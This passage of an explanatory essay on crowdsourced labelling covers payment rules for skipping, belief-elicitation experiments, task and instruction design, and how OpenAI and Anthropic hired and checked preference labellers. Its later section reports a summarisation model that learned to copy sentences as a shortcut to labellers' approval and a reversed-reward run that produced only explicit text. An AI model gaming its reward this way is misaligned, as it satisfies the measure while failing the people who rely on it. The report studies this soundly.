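But skipping can lose useful information. If seven workers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 71% of the time. With a threshold of two-thirds, all seven would skip if they judged their accuracy correctly, and the requester would have no label. Most of the missing labels would be for the hardest items, so a model trained on the rest would be trained on too few difficult cases. Shah and Zhou suggest using the skips to find these items and sending them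 to an expert or more workers.

The rule also cannot prevent confident mistakes. A worker who believes that motor scooters count as bicycles has no reason to skip them. If a scooter appears in a gold question, the worker loses the bonus without being careless or dishonest.

### The payment rule or the skip button?

A requester cannot tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the payment rule, because Shah and Zhou introduced it together with the skip button. They had no group that could skip under either ordinary pay or the additive rule.

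The skip scheme also differed in the advice workers received and the size of the bonus. In the bridge task, its instructions told workers to mark "I'm not sure" for any answer they were unsure about, and repeated the advice when explaining the bonus, so some workers may simply have followed instructions. A perfect worker could also earn at least 24% more under the skip scheme in every task, and about twice as much for identifying heads of countries. Ho and colleagues found that larger bonuses can improve proofreading, so the higher stakes might have made workers more careful. The gain did not come only from starting to pay for accuracy, because the scheme without skipping already included an accuracy bonus.

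Some evidence suggests that much of the improvement came from skipping itself. Shah and Zhou also ran computer simulations in which majority votes improved when workers skipped every question on which their confidence was below 75%. The simulated workers were unpaid and followed the threshold automatically, so the improvement came entirely from leaving out low-confidence answers. Shah and Zhou also say they would not expect moderate changes to the promised amounts to have changed their Mechanical Turk results much, because workers who encounter a rule briefly and for little money won't fully understand it.

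The payment rule is still necessary. If a requester pays for each correct gold answer and nothing for a skip, workers still have a reason to guess. If the requester pays the same for a skip as for an answer, the quickest way to earn money is to skip everything. The doubling rule discourages both. Shah and Zhou expect this to matter more over time, as workers learn how a scheme works and look for ways to exploit it.

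A requester could separate these effects with a small trial of three groups, all with the same skip button, advice and maximum bonus. One group would get a flat payment, another the additive rule and the third the doubling rule. If the flat payment worked as well as the others, the requester could avoid writing gold questions for the bonus and handling complaints from good workers who lost it.

### Giving unsure workers a hint

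In *Millionaire*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) object that skipping leaves the requester with too few labels when many questions are hard. They replaced the skip button with one that shows a hint, so that every question gets a label. A worker who doesn't recognise the Sydney Harbour Bridge, for example, can click the button, read what to look for, such as the pylons, and then choose an answer.

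The payment rule penalises workers for opening a hint, because good workers would otherwise use hints too. This gives workers a reason to answer directly when they can, and lets the requester use the number of hints a worker opens as a sign of skill. Like the doubling rule, it multiplies scores on the gold questions, and Han and colleagues proved that it is the only rule that meets their conditions. They tested it on three Mechanical Turk tasks and report that it produced enough high-quality labels at low cost.

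The method depends on good hints. Han and colleagues assume that workers will be more than 62.5% sure of their answer after reading a hint. Writing a separate hint that helpful for each of 10,000 street photographs could cost more than labelling them. A general hint, such as "a bicycle has pedals and no engine", is cheap, but the requester could put it in the instructions and show it to everyone without a penalty. A misleading hint would be worse than none, because every unsure worker would make the same mistake.

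Shah and Zhou had earlier proposed letting workers revise their answers after seeing a reference. Han and colleagues point out that the reference came from other workers, who might be wrong, and that the method had been tried only in simulations.

### Paying for a stated probability

When a worker skips a question, the requester learns only that the worker's confidence was below the threshold. The requester could learn more by asking for a probability, such as a 70% chance that a photograph shows a bicycle. A scoring rule pays workers according to the probability they state and what turns out to be true. A good rule makes it most profitable to state an honest probability. Lehmann notes that this holds even if the requester checks only some answers, as long as every answer has a chance of being checked.

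Under many scoring rules, a confident number can lead to either a large payment or a very small one, so cautious people may report a number closer to 50% than they believe. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui proposed a rule in which the report changes a person's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, whether or not they like risk.

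Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under such payment rules. Undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, one of which had been selected at random. The researchers told them the chance that the red urn had been selected, for example eight in ten, and asked them to report it, so an honest participant only had to repeat the number.

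The prize was $8. A participant who reported a probability of q for red had these chances of winning it:

- If the selected urn was red, the chance was 1 − (1 − q)².
- If the selected urn was blue, the chance was 1 − q².

If the true probability of red is π and the reported probability is q, the overall chance of winning is 1 − π + 2πq − q², which is highest when q equals π. When the true probability is 80%, an honest report of 80% gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% gives 91% and 51%, or 83% overall.

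The honest report is therefore best, but the other one can look better to a participant who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. It lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. The mistake also costs only eight cents on average, because it lowers the overall chance of winning $8 by one percentage point.

Danz and colleagues recruited about 60 people for each version of the experiment. They told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but varied what else people knew about the incentive.

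| What participants knew about the incentive | Misreported, all rounds | Misreported when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| How the prize draw worked, the odds for every possible report, and the odds they had earned after each round | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the prize draw, without the odds | 24.5% | 27.8% |
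| Only the prize and the advice that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People misreported almost twice as often with full information as with only the prize and the advice, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The misreports missed the true number by 17 points on average. With full information, 85% of participants misreported at least once, and the misreports tended towards 50%. Some participants said afterwards that they chose 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was.

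The calculator was meant to help people who couldn't combine the two sets of odds. It seems to have helped, although the improvement was not statistically significant by the usual standard. People who had it still misreported more often than those who never saw the odds.

Another group started with only the prize and the advice, but after each round they learned what chance of winning their reports had earned. They misreported 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two. In a further test, Danz and colleagues removed the question about urns and just asked people to choose among the pairs of odds. A large majority did not pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. So the problem seems to lie in how people respond to the bets, not only in how they understand the question.

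Requesters want judgements that workers form themselves, which is harder than repeating a number. Danz and colleagues also tested this kind of judgement by asking participants to update their reports after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. With full information, 33% of these reports were more than 15 points from the correct probability, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other versions. The effect is smaller but in the same direction.

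Such errors can also change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which people do sums and then estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. Among participants who hadn't seen the odds, men's estimates were 15 points higher than women's after accounting for performance. The gap was only four points among those who had seen them, and could easily have been due to chance.

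*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely but adds no evidence from new participants.

Everyone in the urn experiment could win the prize, so the results do not show that payment is useless. An online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon is a better test of whether payment helps. It compared the binarized scoring rule and another incentive method with simply asking people for their beliefs. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, the methods that are better in theory did not always produce better data.

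### Simple to state is not simple to work out

The doubling rule takes three sentences to explain, which Shah and Zhou count as an advantage. But a worker who understands the rule still has to work out when to answer. Workers in the bridge task read that each correct gold answer would raise the bonus by 50% and any wrong one would reduce it to zero. The instructions did not tell them to answer only when they were more than 67% sure, and many people would probably guess that the threshold was 50%.

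The version with confidence levels was even harder. In the bridge task, workers could mark an answer "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", or choose "I don't know". If they marked an answer "absolutely sure", the bonus rose by 50% if it was right and fell to zero if it was wrong. If they marked it "moderately sure", the bonus rose by 40% if it was right and halved if it was wrong. The most profitable strategy is to choose "I don't know" below about 56% confidence, "moderately sure" from there to 83%, and "absolutely sure" above that. Few workers would work this out for a bonus of at most 20 cents. Answers with higher stated confidence were more accurate, but that could have happened without the payments, because people who say they are absolutely sure are often right.

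Most workers will therefore rely on advice. The advice in the urn experiment was exact, since participants only had to report what they believed. "If you are not sure, skip" is easier to misread. Someone who is 70% sure might reasonably say they are not sure and skip a question that the payment rule rewards them for answering. A requester could avoid this by stating the threshold, for example by telling workers to answer if they expect to be right at least two times in three.

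The urn experiment is a reason for caution about showing workers every payoff, but its results may not carry over to the doubling rule. Misreporting by ten points cost participants very little, whereas a worker who is 80% sure and skips under a 50% threshold gives up more than a third of their expected bonus. With a skip button, workers also make one simple choice instead of reporting a precise number. Danz and colleagues expected people to give better answers to a simpler question, with a dollar for guessing their rank correctly, than under the binarized rule with full information. Still, skipping is the safer option, so workers might do it too often for the same reason that participants moved their reports towards 50%.

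Danz and colleagues propose two checks that a requester could adapt. The first is to explain the payment fully to some workers and only briefly to others, then see whether the full explanation brings workers' choices closer to the intended ones. The second is to offer the bet without the labelling task. For the doubling rule, the requester could ask workers to choose between 10 cents for certain and a 60% chance of 20 cents. If most take the 10 cents, the requester should expect them to skip questions they would probably get right.

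## Simpler tasks, instructions and interfaces

A requester can change the task by rewording the instructions, rearranging the screen or splitting the job into smaller pieces. Many requesters would do well to try this before changing the pay, because a bonus can't help workers who have misunderstood the question.

In *Keep it simple*, Finnerty, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2013) tried a variety of reward schemes in one experiment. In another, they varied the complexity of the task and the interface and measured the effect on workers' attention. They hoped to turn the results into guidelines for requesters. The abstract gives no results for either experiment, so it is not evidence that simpler rewards or tasks produced better labels, despite the paper's title.

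### Cognitive load

Finnerty and colleagues cite John Sweller's 1988 work on cognitive load, meaning the mental resources that a task demands. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and they perform worse when a task requires more. Rahmanian and Davis (2013), in *Crowdsourcing, Cognitive Load, and User Interface Design*, describe three kinds of load:

- Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, given what the person already knows. Spotting a bicycle in a dark photograph is hard however the requester presents it.
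- Extraneous load comes from the way the person has to do the task, such as scrolling back and forth between the photograph and the answer buttons.
- Germane load is the effort of learning a pattern, for example by studying borderline photographs until the rule becomes clear.

The theory supports removing extraneous load, but not shortening everything. Three example photographs give the worker more to take in, but may make the next hundred easier to label.

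Making careful work easier can also replace a bonus. The worker in the earlier example needed a bonus of more than 25 cents to make careful work worthwhile, but would have needed less, or none, if the interface had made that work easier. Kucherbaev (2016), in *Quality Assurance Strategies in Microtask Crowdsourcing*, notes that a requester can sometimes design a task so that doing it well takes no longer than cheating.

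### Ranking, sorting or rating the same pictures

Rahmanian and Davis tested the theory on Mechanical Turk by changing how workers entered their answers while keeping the reward at five cents. Workers judged how similar ten pictures were to a target picture, using one of three interfaces:

- Rank: give each picture a different number from 1 to 10, with 10 for the most similar.
- Sort: drag the pictures into order, with the whole list shifting at each move.
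- Rate: give each picture a score from 1 to 5, using the same score as often as they liked.

The researchers posted about 50 copies of the task for each of six sets of pictures under each interface. They combined the answers into one ranking per set and compared it with an expert ranking. The table shows how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

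| Interface | Airplanes | Cars | Flowers | Fruit | Horses | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Sort | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Rate | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

Rating gave the best list for all six sets. If the three interfaces were equally good, one of them would come top every time in less than 1% of such experiments. Rahmanian and Davis attribute rating's success to the lighter load on workers. Rating requires them to compare each picture with the target, while ranking also requires them to compare the ten pictures with one another, up to 45 pairs in all.

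Other explanations are possible. The Rank interface asked for a 10 for the most similar picture, but people usually think of first place as number 1, so some workers may have entered their lists in reverse order. The researchers also averaged the scores from the Rate interface but merged the ordered lists from the other two differently, which could account for part of the gap. Workers reported almost the same difficulty for all three interfaces, so either they didn't notice the extra load or it was not the main problem. A requester who only asked workers how hard the task was would have missed a large difference in quality.

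No interface did well on the "models" set. Workers may have had a different idea of similarity from the experts, which a new layout can't fix.

### A clumsy form is also a pay cut

In a second experiment, Rahmanian and Davis asked workers to sort pictures into categories, again for five cents. The simpler form had category buttons under each picture. The clumsier one had all the pictures at the top, and workers selected picture numbers for each category at the bottom, so they had to keep scrolling. The table also includes hourly pay, calculated from the average times.

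| Pictures and form | Average time | Hourly pay | Answers collected | Workers who gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pictures, simple | 76 seconds | $2.37 | 20 in about 7 hours | 3 |
| 12 pictures, clumsy | 139 seconds | $1.29 | 20 in about 17 hours | 12 |
| 21 pictures, simple | 137 seconds | $1.31 | 20 in about 24 hours | 7 |
| 21 pictures, clumsy | 244 seconds | $0.74 | 11 in 38 hours | 62 |

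Rahmanian and Davis conclude that workers avoid complicated interfaces. But the reward was always five cents, so the clumsy form also paid much less per hour. Comparing the two middle rows roughly separates the effects of interface and pay, because hourly pay is almost the same in both. There, the clumsy form collected its answers sooner than the simple one, although a somewhat larger share of workers gave up on it. This suggests that low hourly pay caused much of the delay, though the numbers are tiny and the jobs differed in length.

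Accuracy was close to 100% with both forms in the 12-picture job, but the interface seemed to matter a good deal in the similarity task. This fits the theory, because putting pictures into obvious categories takes so little thought that workers can cope with a bad form. Judging fine degrees of similarity takes more thought, and using a bad form takes up some of the attention workers need for it.

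### Lazy workers or confusing tasks?

Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, object that researchers who study incentives treat workers as lazy and likely to submit poor work unless the pay discourages it. Software designers, by contrast, usually blame the design when people make mistakes. To find out how often instructions cause mistakes, Wu and Quinn showed workers screenshots of 135 real Mechanical Turk tasks, each from a different requester, and collected three ratings per task.

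The instructions scored higher than Wu and Quinn expected. They averaged 4.10 out of 5 for vocabulary, specifying the data required and logical order, and 125 of the 135 tasks averaged at least 3. Workers were less confident that they could give correct answers, averaging 3.60.

Those ratings may be too favourable. Requesters who wrote bad instructions and got bad labels may have left the platform, as Wu and Quinn point out, and 128 of the 135 requesters had posted tasks before. The workers also rated screenshots without doing the tasks, so they may have missed ambiguities, such as whether a motor scooter counts when the question is "Does the photo show a bike?"

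A separate survey, reported in *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), found more problems. Huynh and colleagues judged the instructions incomplete, unrelated or ambiguous in 28% of 56 tasks, though they found none completely unclear. Workers who meet an ambiguous instruction may fall back on their experience of similar tasks. For example, someone who recently labelled every two-wheeled vehicle may still count scooters as bikes, even if they are diligent and well paid.

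Better instructions are not always enough. In *Crowdsourcing airway annotations in chest computed tomography images*, researchers asked workers to outline the inner and outer edges of airways in medical scans. They had revised the instructions after an earlier study, but 57.2% of the annotations were still invalid. Most workers produced both valid and invalid outlines, so a small group of cheats can't have been the main cause. The researchers suggest building checks into the interface, such as requiring one outline to lie inside the other. This would catch some unusable outlines while the worker could still correct them, without adding to the instructions, though it would not ensure that outlines were accurate.

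### What an extra line of instruction does

Wu and Quinn also tested popular advice for writing instructions. They took one task, in which workers had to extract information from a picture and supply a shortened web address, and wrote eight versions of it. The first broke all seven of the rules they were testing, and each of the others followed just one:

- Use bullet points.
- Define what each answer means.
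- Specify the format.
- Name the tools to use.
- Give examples.
- Explain what will get the work approved or rejected.
- Make every question answerable regardless of the other answers.

Fifteen workers did each version for 75 cents. None of the seven differed significantly in accuracy from the version that broke every rule. But with so few workers, a difference had to reach 32 percentage points to be significant. Naming the tools raised accuracy by 30 points, while bullet points changed it by only three.

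Some of the seven versions did differ significantly from one another. The version that named the tools beat the one with independent questions by 50 points, and the version with examples beat it by 40. Many workers had forgotten to shorten the web address, and both the tools and the examples showed them how. The advice seems to have worked where it addressed a mistake workers were making, so a requester should look at the errors in a small trial before adding advice.

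Extra instructions can also put workers off. When the instructions explained the grounds for approval and rejection, the share of workers who accepted the task after previewing it fell by 45 percentage points. This version had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91, and Wu and Quinn attribute the drop to its length. The content could also be responsible, because it told workers why they might not be paid. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the same general trade-off, in which detailed instructions improve results but fewer workers take the task.

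The accuracy results are less reliable because workers saw the instructions before accepting the task, and those who accepted a long version may have differed from those who accepted a short one.

### Rewriting one instruction

Suppose the requester with the street photographs starts with this instruction: "Carefully indicate whether each image is bike-related. Poor work will be rejected." The instruction is short, but workers have to guess what most of it means. The requester could improve it in six steps.

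1. Ask about something visible. A cycle lane or a helmet might be "bike-related", so the question becomes "Does this photo show a bicycle?"
2. Define the word where workers are likely to go wrong. "Pedals and no engine" rules out motor scooters but might also rule out electric bicycles. "Two wheels and pedals" keeps the electric ones.
3. Settle the common borderline cases, such as a bicycle half hidden by a van or printed on a poster. The right answer depends on what the labels are for. A system that helps cars avoid cyclists needs the first and not the second.
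4. Add a "can't tell" button for photographs that are too dark or blurred.
5. Drop "carefully" and the threat, neither of which explains what good work is.
6. Put the definition next to the buttons, so that workers don't have to scroll or remember it.

The instruction now reads:

> Does this photo show a real bicycle? A bicycle has two wheels and pedals. Electric bicycles count, but motor scooters and pictures of bicycles do not. If you can see any part of a bicycle, choose "yes". If the photo is too dark or blurred to judge, choose "can't tell".

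This is about four times as long as the original but only about half as long as Wu and Quinn's shorter versions. Each sentence settles a choice that workers would otherwise make themselves.

The new wording could improve accuracy far more than pay is likely to. The two workers who counted scooters as bicycles each labelled only 67 of 100 photographs correctly. If the new wording removed that mistake and changed nothing else, each would get 97 right. *In Search of Ambiguity* points out that combining labels afterwards has limited benefit if the instructions confused many of the workers.

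The requester should then test the wording before paying for 10,000 labels. The TaskMate system has workers look for ambiguities in the instructions before the requester releases the whole job. A cheaper method is for the requester to label 20 awkward photographs and have a few workers label the same ones. The requester should look for photographs where the workers agree with one another but not with the requester, since a shared misreading will not show up as disagreement among the workers.

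### How much to put in one task

Requesters also have to decide how much work to put in each task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Toward Automatic Task Design*, using a job in which workers typed tags describing pictures. They posted 38 versions on Mechanical Turk, varying the reward from one to ten cents, and the number of pictures per task and tags per picture from one to ten each. Five workers did each task.

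One of their measures of quality was how many different tags matched those that players of von Ahn and Dabbish's labelling game had given the same picture. This formula predicted the number well:

matching tags per worker = 0.72 × pictures × ln(tags per picture + 1)

Because of the logarithm, each further tag for the same picture adds fewer expected matches than the one before. A worker asked for nine tags should produce about 4.5 matching tags if each is for a different picture, but about 1.7 if all nine are for the same picture.

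Huang and colleagues then compared designs with the same budget of about $5 and the same pay per tag. At one cent a tag, tasks that asked for one tag on each of ten pictures yielded 60% more matching tags per dollar than tasks that asked for four tags on one picture. At a third of a cent a tag, the improved design yielded 71% more than the standard one.

The 60% figure is better evidence about design. Amazon charged a fee of 10% of the reward or half a cent, whichever was more, so one-cent tasks were expensive to post. At the lower rate, the improved design put more work into each task, which saved enough in fees to buy 27% more tags. At the higher rate, the two designs yielded almost the same number of tags, 440 and 450, so nearly all the gain came from spreading them over more pictures. However, Huang and colleagues ran the designs about a month apart, so a change in the workforce could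 have affected the comparison.

Requesters also do not always want matching tags. The instructions asked for "relevant and non-obvious tags", but a tag that many game players typed is likely to be obvious. For a street scene, a requester training a system to recognise damage would rather pay for the fourth tag, "cracked headlight", than for the first, "car".

Huang and colleagues' improved tasks were larger but asked for less about each picture. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng and colleagues instead studied splitting a job into smaller tasks. According to the survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), they found that simpler tasks took longer in total but produced better work and suited people working with interruptions. The survey also cites Rogstadius and colleagues' finding that accuracy typically falls as tasks become more complex.

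Different people can also do different parts of a job. Kucherbaev describes a method for correcting text in which some workers find the errors, others fix them and a third group checks the result. The last group has no reason to defend the corrections, because other people made them. But the requester pays three groups for the same passage, so the method is worth using only if it works better than paying three people to proofread the passage independently.

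### What simplification can lose

The most serious risk in splitting a task is that workers lose context they need. *Task design for crowdsourced glioma cell annotation in microscopy images* describes a trial in which workers marked cells in microscope pictures that the researchers had cut into tiles. The crowd scored 0.78 on smaller tiles and 0.70 on larger ones, on a scale where 1 means it found every cell and made no wrong marks. The researchers still did not use the smallest tiles in the main job. They cut pictures of the denser cell type into 16 tiles but pictures of a thinly spread type into only four, because workers who saw few cells were at greater risk of marking things that weren't cells.

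Text has the same problem. "I'm going to kill you" can be a threat or a joke between friends playing a game. A task that shows only that sentence is easier to read, but it does not give labellers enough information to label it correctly.

Splitting a judgement into several questions can also make the final label less accurate. Suppose a requester defines harassment as a comment that is insulting, targets a particular person and is not quoting someone else, then asks about each condition separately and combines the answers. If workers answer each question correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, a comment that meets all three conditions gets the right label only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857). The split improves results for these comments only if workers asked the single question would have recognised fewer than 86% of them. It may still be worthwhile,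 because the requester can see which condition causes the errors.

Simple answer options can force ambiguous items into categories that don't fit. If "yes" and "no" are the only choices, workers have to guess when a photograph is too dark to judge. A "can't tell" button complicates the task slightly and, like Shah and Zhou's skip button, needs some safeguard against overuse, but the data would be worse without it.

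A simple task may also be easier to cheat on. *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation Experimentation*, a review of how crowds judge search results, says that complicated tasks deter cheats, but that a poor interface or poor instructions can lead qualified workers to make mistakes. To deter cheats, a requester can require an answer that is hard to fake, such as a short reason for the label. This is better than making the page confusing, which also puts off honest workers.

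### Showing workers their progress

Bernaschina, Catallo and colleagues (2015), in *On the Role of Task Design in Crowdsourcing Campaigns*, tested a small change to the interface alongside two changes to pay. They recruited 253 people through CrowdFlower, another labelling platform, to judge whether pictures had to do with cooking. Each person could label up to 1,000 pictures and leave at any time. The researchers combined three choices, which made eight groups:

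- Some workers could see how much they had earned and how many pictures were left, and others could not.
- Some earned a piece rate of a tenth of a cent per picture, and others earned the same rate only for completed batches, which is a form of quota.
- Some also earned a bonus of a fifth of a cent for each correct answer.

Showing workers their progress increased the number of pictures they labelled, by 85% among those who had both the piece rate and the bonus. The bonus improved accuracy, mostly for workers paid by the batch. But it also tripled the pay for a correct answer, and no group earned the higher rate regardless of accuracy, so the gain in accuracy could come partly from the higher pay itself.

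The effect of the progress display on accuracy is less clear because the paper gives conflicting results. For workers paid by the batch, it reports that the bonus raised accuracy from 81% to 87% without the display and from 86% to 89% with it, which would mean that the display helped. But it also reports that the display lowered these workers' accuracy by about four points. The figures would fit this second statement if the "with" and "without" labels were swapped. The apparent drop just missed statistical significance. Bernaschina and colleagues suggest that knowing how many pictures are left may encourage people to hurry.

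They consider a large increase in output worth a small loss of accuracy. But under a piece rate the requester pays for every extra label, so the display speeds up labelling without lowering the cost per label. It would be most useful to a requester who can't find enough workers.

Feedback on quality, unlike information about progress, could tell a worker that scooters don't count. Kucherbaev's review describes Shepherd, a system in which an expert comments on people's work as they do it, and reports that feedback on performance improved results. The review also says that people who assessed their own work did better overall and improved over time. Self-assessment costs the requester much less than an expert's time, but it can't correct a worker who has misunderstood the instructions and is sure of the answer.

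### Separating a better design from better pay

To find out whether design matters more than pay, a requester has to vary both in the same experiment. The simplest version has four groups, which combine the old or new instructions with plain pay or an accuracy bonus. The requester should assign workers at random after they have accepted the task, as Ho and colleagues did. Suppose the results look like this:

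| | Plain pay | Accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 67% correct | 68% correct |
| New instructions | 90% correct | 95% correct |

In this invented case, the new instructions add 23 points under plain pay, while the bonus adds only one point under the old instructions. The bonus adds five points under the new instructions, once workers understand the question. Two separate experiments, one on pay with the old instructions and one on instructions with plain pay, would have missed this larger effect. However, detecting that a bonus helps more with one design than another takes about four times as many workers as detecting an average effect of the same size.

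The experiment also needs to control for hourly pay. If the new version takes half as long and the reward stays the same, workers earn twice as much per hour, as they nearly did with Rahmanian and Davis's simpler form. A fifth group could do the new version for a lower reward that keeps hourly pay the same. If this group does as well as the one on the full reward, the higher hourly pay did not cause the improvement.

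Few of the experiments meet this standard. Bernaschina and colleagues come closest because they randomly assigned people to every combination of pay and progress display, but they did not test simpler instructions or a simpler task. Mason and Watts varied both pay and the difficulty of sorting traffic photographs, but they did not test better ways of presenting equally difficult photographs. Wu and Quinn changed the instructions and kept the reward fixed. Finnerty and colleagues studied rewards and complexity in separate experiments.

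Huang and colleagues varied both the reward and the layout across their 38 trial versions, and could accurately predict the number of useful tags without considering the reward. Much of that accuracy comes from the number of tags requested, since a task that asks for 20 tags will produce more than one that asks for two, whatever it pays. The result is therefore not strong evidence that design matters more than pay. Huang and colleagues say their results neither confirm nor contradict Mason and Watts's finding on pay.

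Such experiments are scarce partly because they are hard to run. *On the impact of predicate complexity in crowdsourced classification tasks* (2020) points out that labelling platforms have no built-in support for controlled experiments, so even assigning different workers to different versions takes extra work. Incomplete reporting also makes studies harder to compare. Ramírez (2021), in *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments*, asked researchers what a paper should disclose, and some wanted the source code of the task page instead of a screenshot, so that others could run exactly the same task.

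## How AI companies hire, pay and check the people who compare model outputs

Most of the experiments described so far paid strangers for short tasks. AI companies that collect preference labels have often worked differently. Four projects from 2019 to 2022, three at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, published enough detail about their labelling to compare. Their researchers put more effort into choosing workers and talking to them than into the payment formula. Given their dates, these projects show how the method developed but not what large laboratories pay now.

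### Gold questions and a model that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train language models on preference labels. The models continued stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and summarised Reddit posts and news articles. Workers chose the best of four outputs. OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI, a company that recruits and manages labellers. The paper describes the checks on the labelling in detail but leaves out the workers' pay.

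Scale first taught the task to a few workers it trusted, using short instructions and examples that the researchers had labelled. These workers then labelled a large set of outputs, and Scale turned the ones they agreed on into gold questions. It mixed these with the real questions and removed freelancers who did badly on the gold ones. The gold questions test whether a worker agrees with the trusted workers, who could share a mistake. Their outputs also came from the model before training, so as the model's writing changed, workers could tell gold questions from real ones more and more easily.

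The bigger problem was speed, because OpenAI kept retraining the model while the labels came in and Scale had to return them quickly. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model. Finding good workers was also expensive, because workers had to answer gold questions that the researchers couldn't use for training. In a short project, these questions could cost more than the training labels.

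The instructions told workers to mark down summaries that contained information missing from the original, but did not mention copying. The trained model copied too much, taking whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that the workers were judging something other than what the researchers wanted. Copied sentences are easy to recognise and almost certain to be accurate, so a worker can work fast by mainly looking for copying. Copying did improve accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model that had learned only from human-written summaries. But the model had learned a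 shortcut from the labels, and stricter gold questions based on the same instructions would not have revealed it.

In another accident, a programming error reversed the reward during one training run. The instructions told workers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that any worker should be able to stop a run.

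### Hourly pay, training and a chat room

OpenAI changed almost everything about the labelling for its next project, which also summarised Reddit posts. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), it sent workers large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the labels. It also dealt with workers directly instead of leaving quality control to Scale.

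Before writing the instructions, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few people to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They then recruited more workers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. During paid training, new workers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

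Workers earned an hourly wage, however many comparisons they completed. This removes the incentive to rush that a piece rate creates, but it also lets workers get paid for doing very little, which a minimum speed helps to prevent.

About 10% to 20% of each worker's questions were comparisons from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show workers where they differed from others. Workers could ask about hard cases in a chat room or at office hours, and sometimes discussed them with a researcher by video. To slow them down, the task had them write what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss.

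The hourly workers' earnings still depended on quality, because the researchers dismissed the worst performers. A worker with months of paid hours ahead has more to lose from dismissal than a Mechanical Turk worker has from one rejected task. This incentive resembles the fear of rejection that Ho and colleagues inferred from their proofreading experiment, except that the hourly workers could find out what the requester wanted.

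The procedure took thousands of hours of workers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own to collect about 65,000 comparisons.

### An entrance test for labellers

For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, the company tested workers before hiring them. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. Candidates had to do well on four measures:

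- They flagged toxic, violent, political or otherwise sensitive text, and the researchers compared their flags with their own.
- They ranked several outputs by quality, which the researchers again compared with their own rankings.
- They wrote responses to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored out of seven.
- They said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

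The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two measures and a score of six on the third, but treated these as guides and used their judgement to make the final choice. They used the fourth measure to build a team that could recognise offensive text about many groups, since they could not legally hire by demographic group.

There is little evidence that the test made the labels more consistent. OpenAI also hired people from the same companies without testing them and used them only to evaluate the finished models. These untested workers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened workers. The test may still have been useful, because it was mainly meant to find people who noticed harmful content, which an overall agreement rate hardly measures. The two groups also may not have compared equally difficult outputs.

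OpenAI also checked whether its reward models could predict the choices of workers they had not been trained on. It divided the workers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by workers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the fifth, so what they learned mostly applied to other workers hired in the same way.

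OpenAI changed its instructions to workers during the project, most importantly on what counted as a good answer. When workers labelled the training data, it told them to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and avoiding harm first, because it said these were what it really cared about. Bonuses could not have prevented this mismatch, since a worker who followed the first instructions perfectly would sometimes have chosen the wrong output under the second.

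The account of how OpenAI hired and trained the contractors omits their pay. In an anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 contractors who replied agreed that their pay was fair, and all 19 said the instructions were clear. But fewer than half the contractors replied, and the survey would have missed anyone who had already left over the pay.

### Judging workers by their writing

Anthropic used lighter checks for the chatbot described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Workers chatted with the model about anything they liked and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

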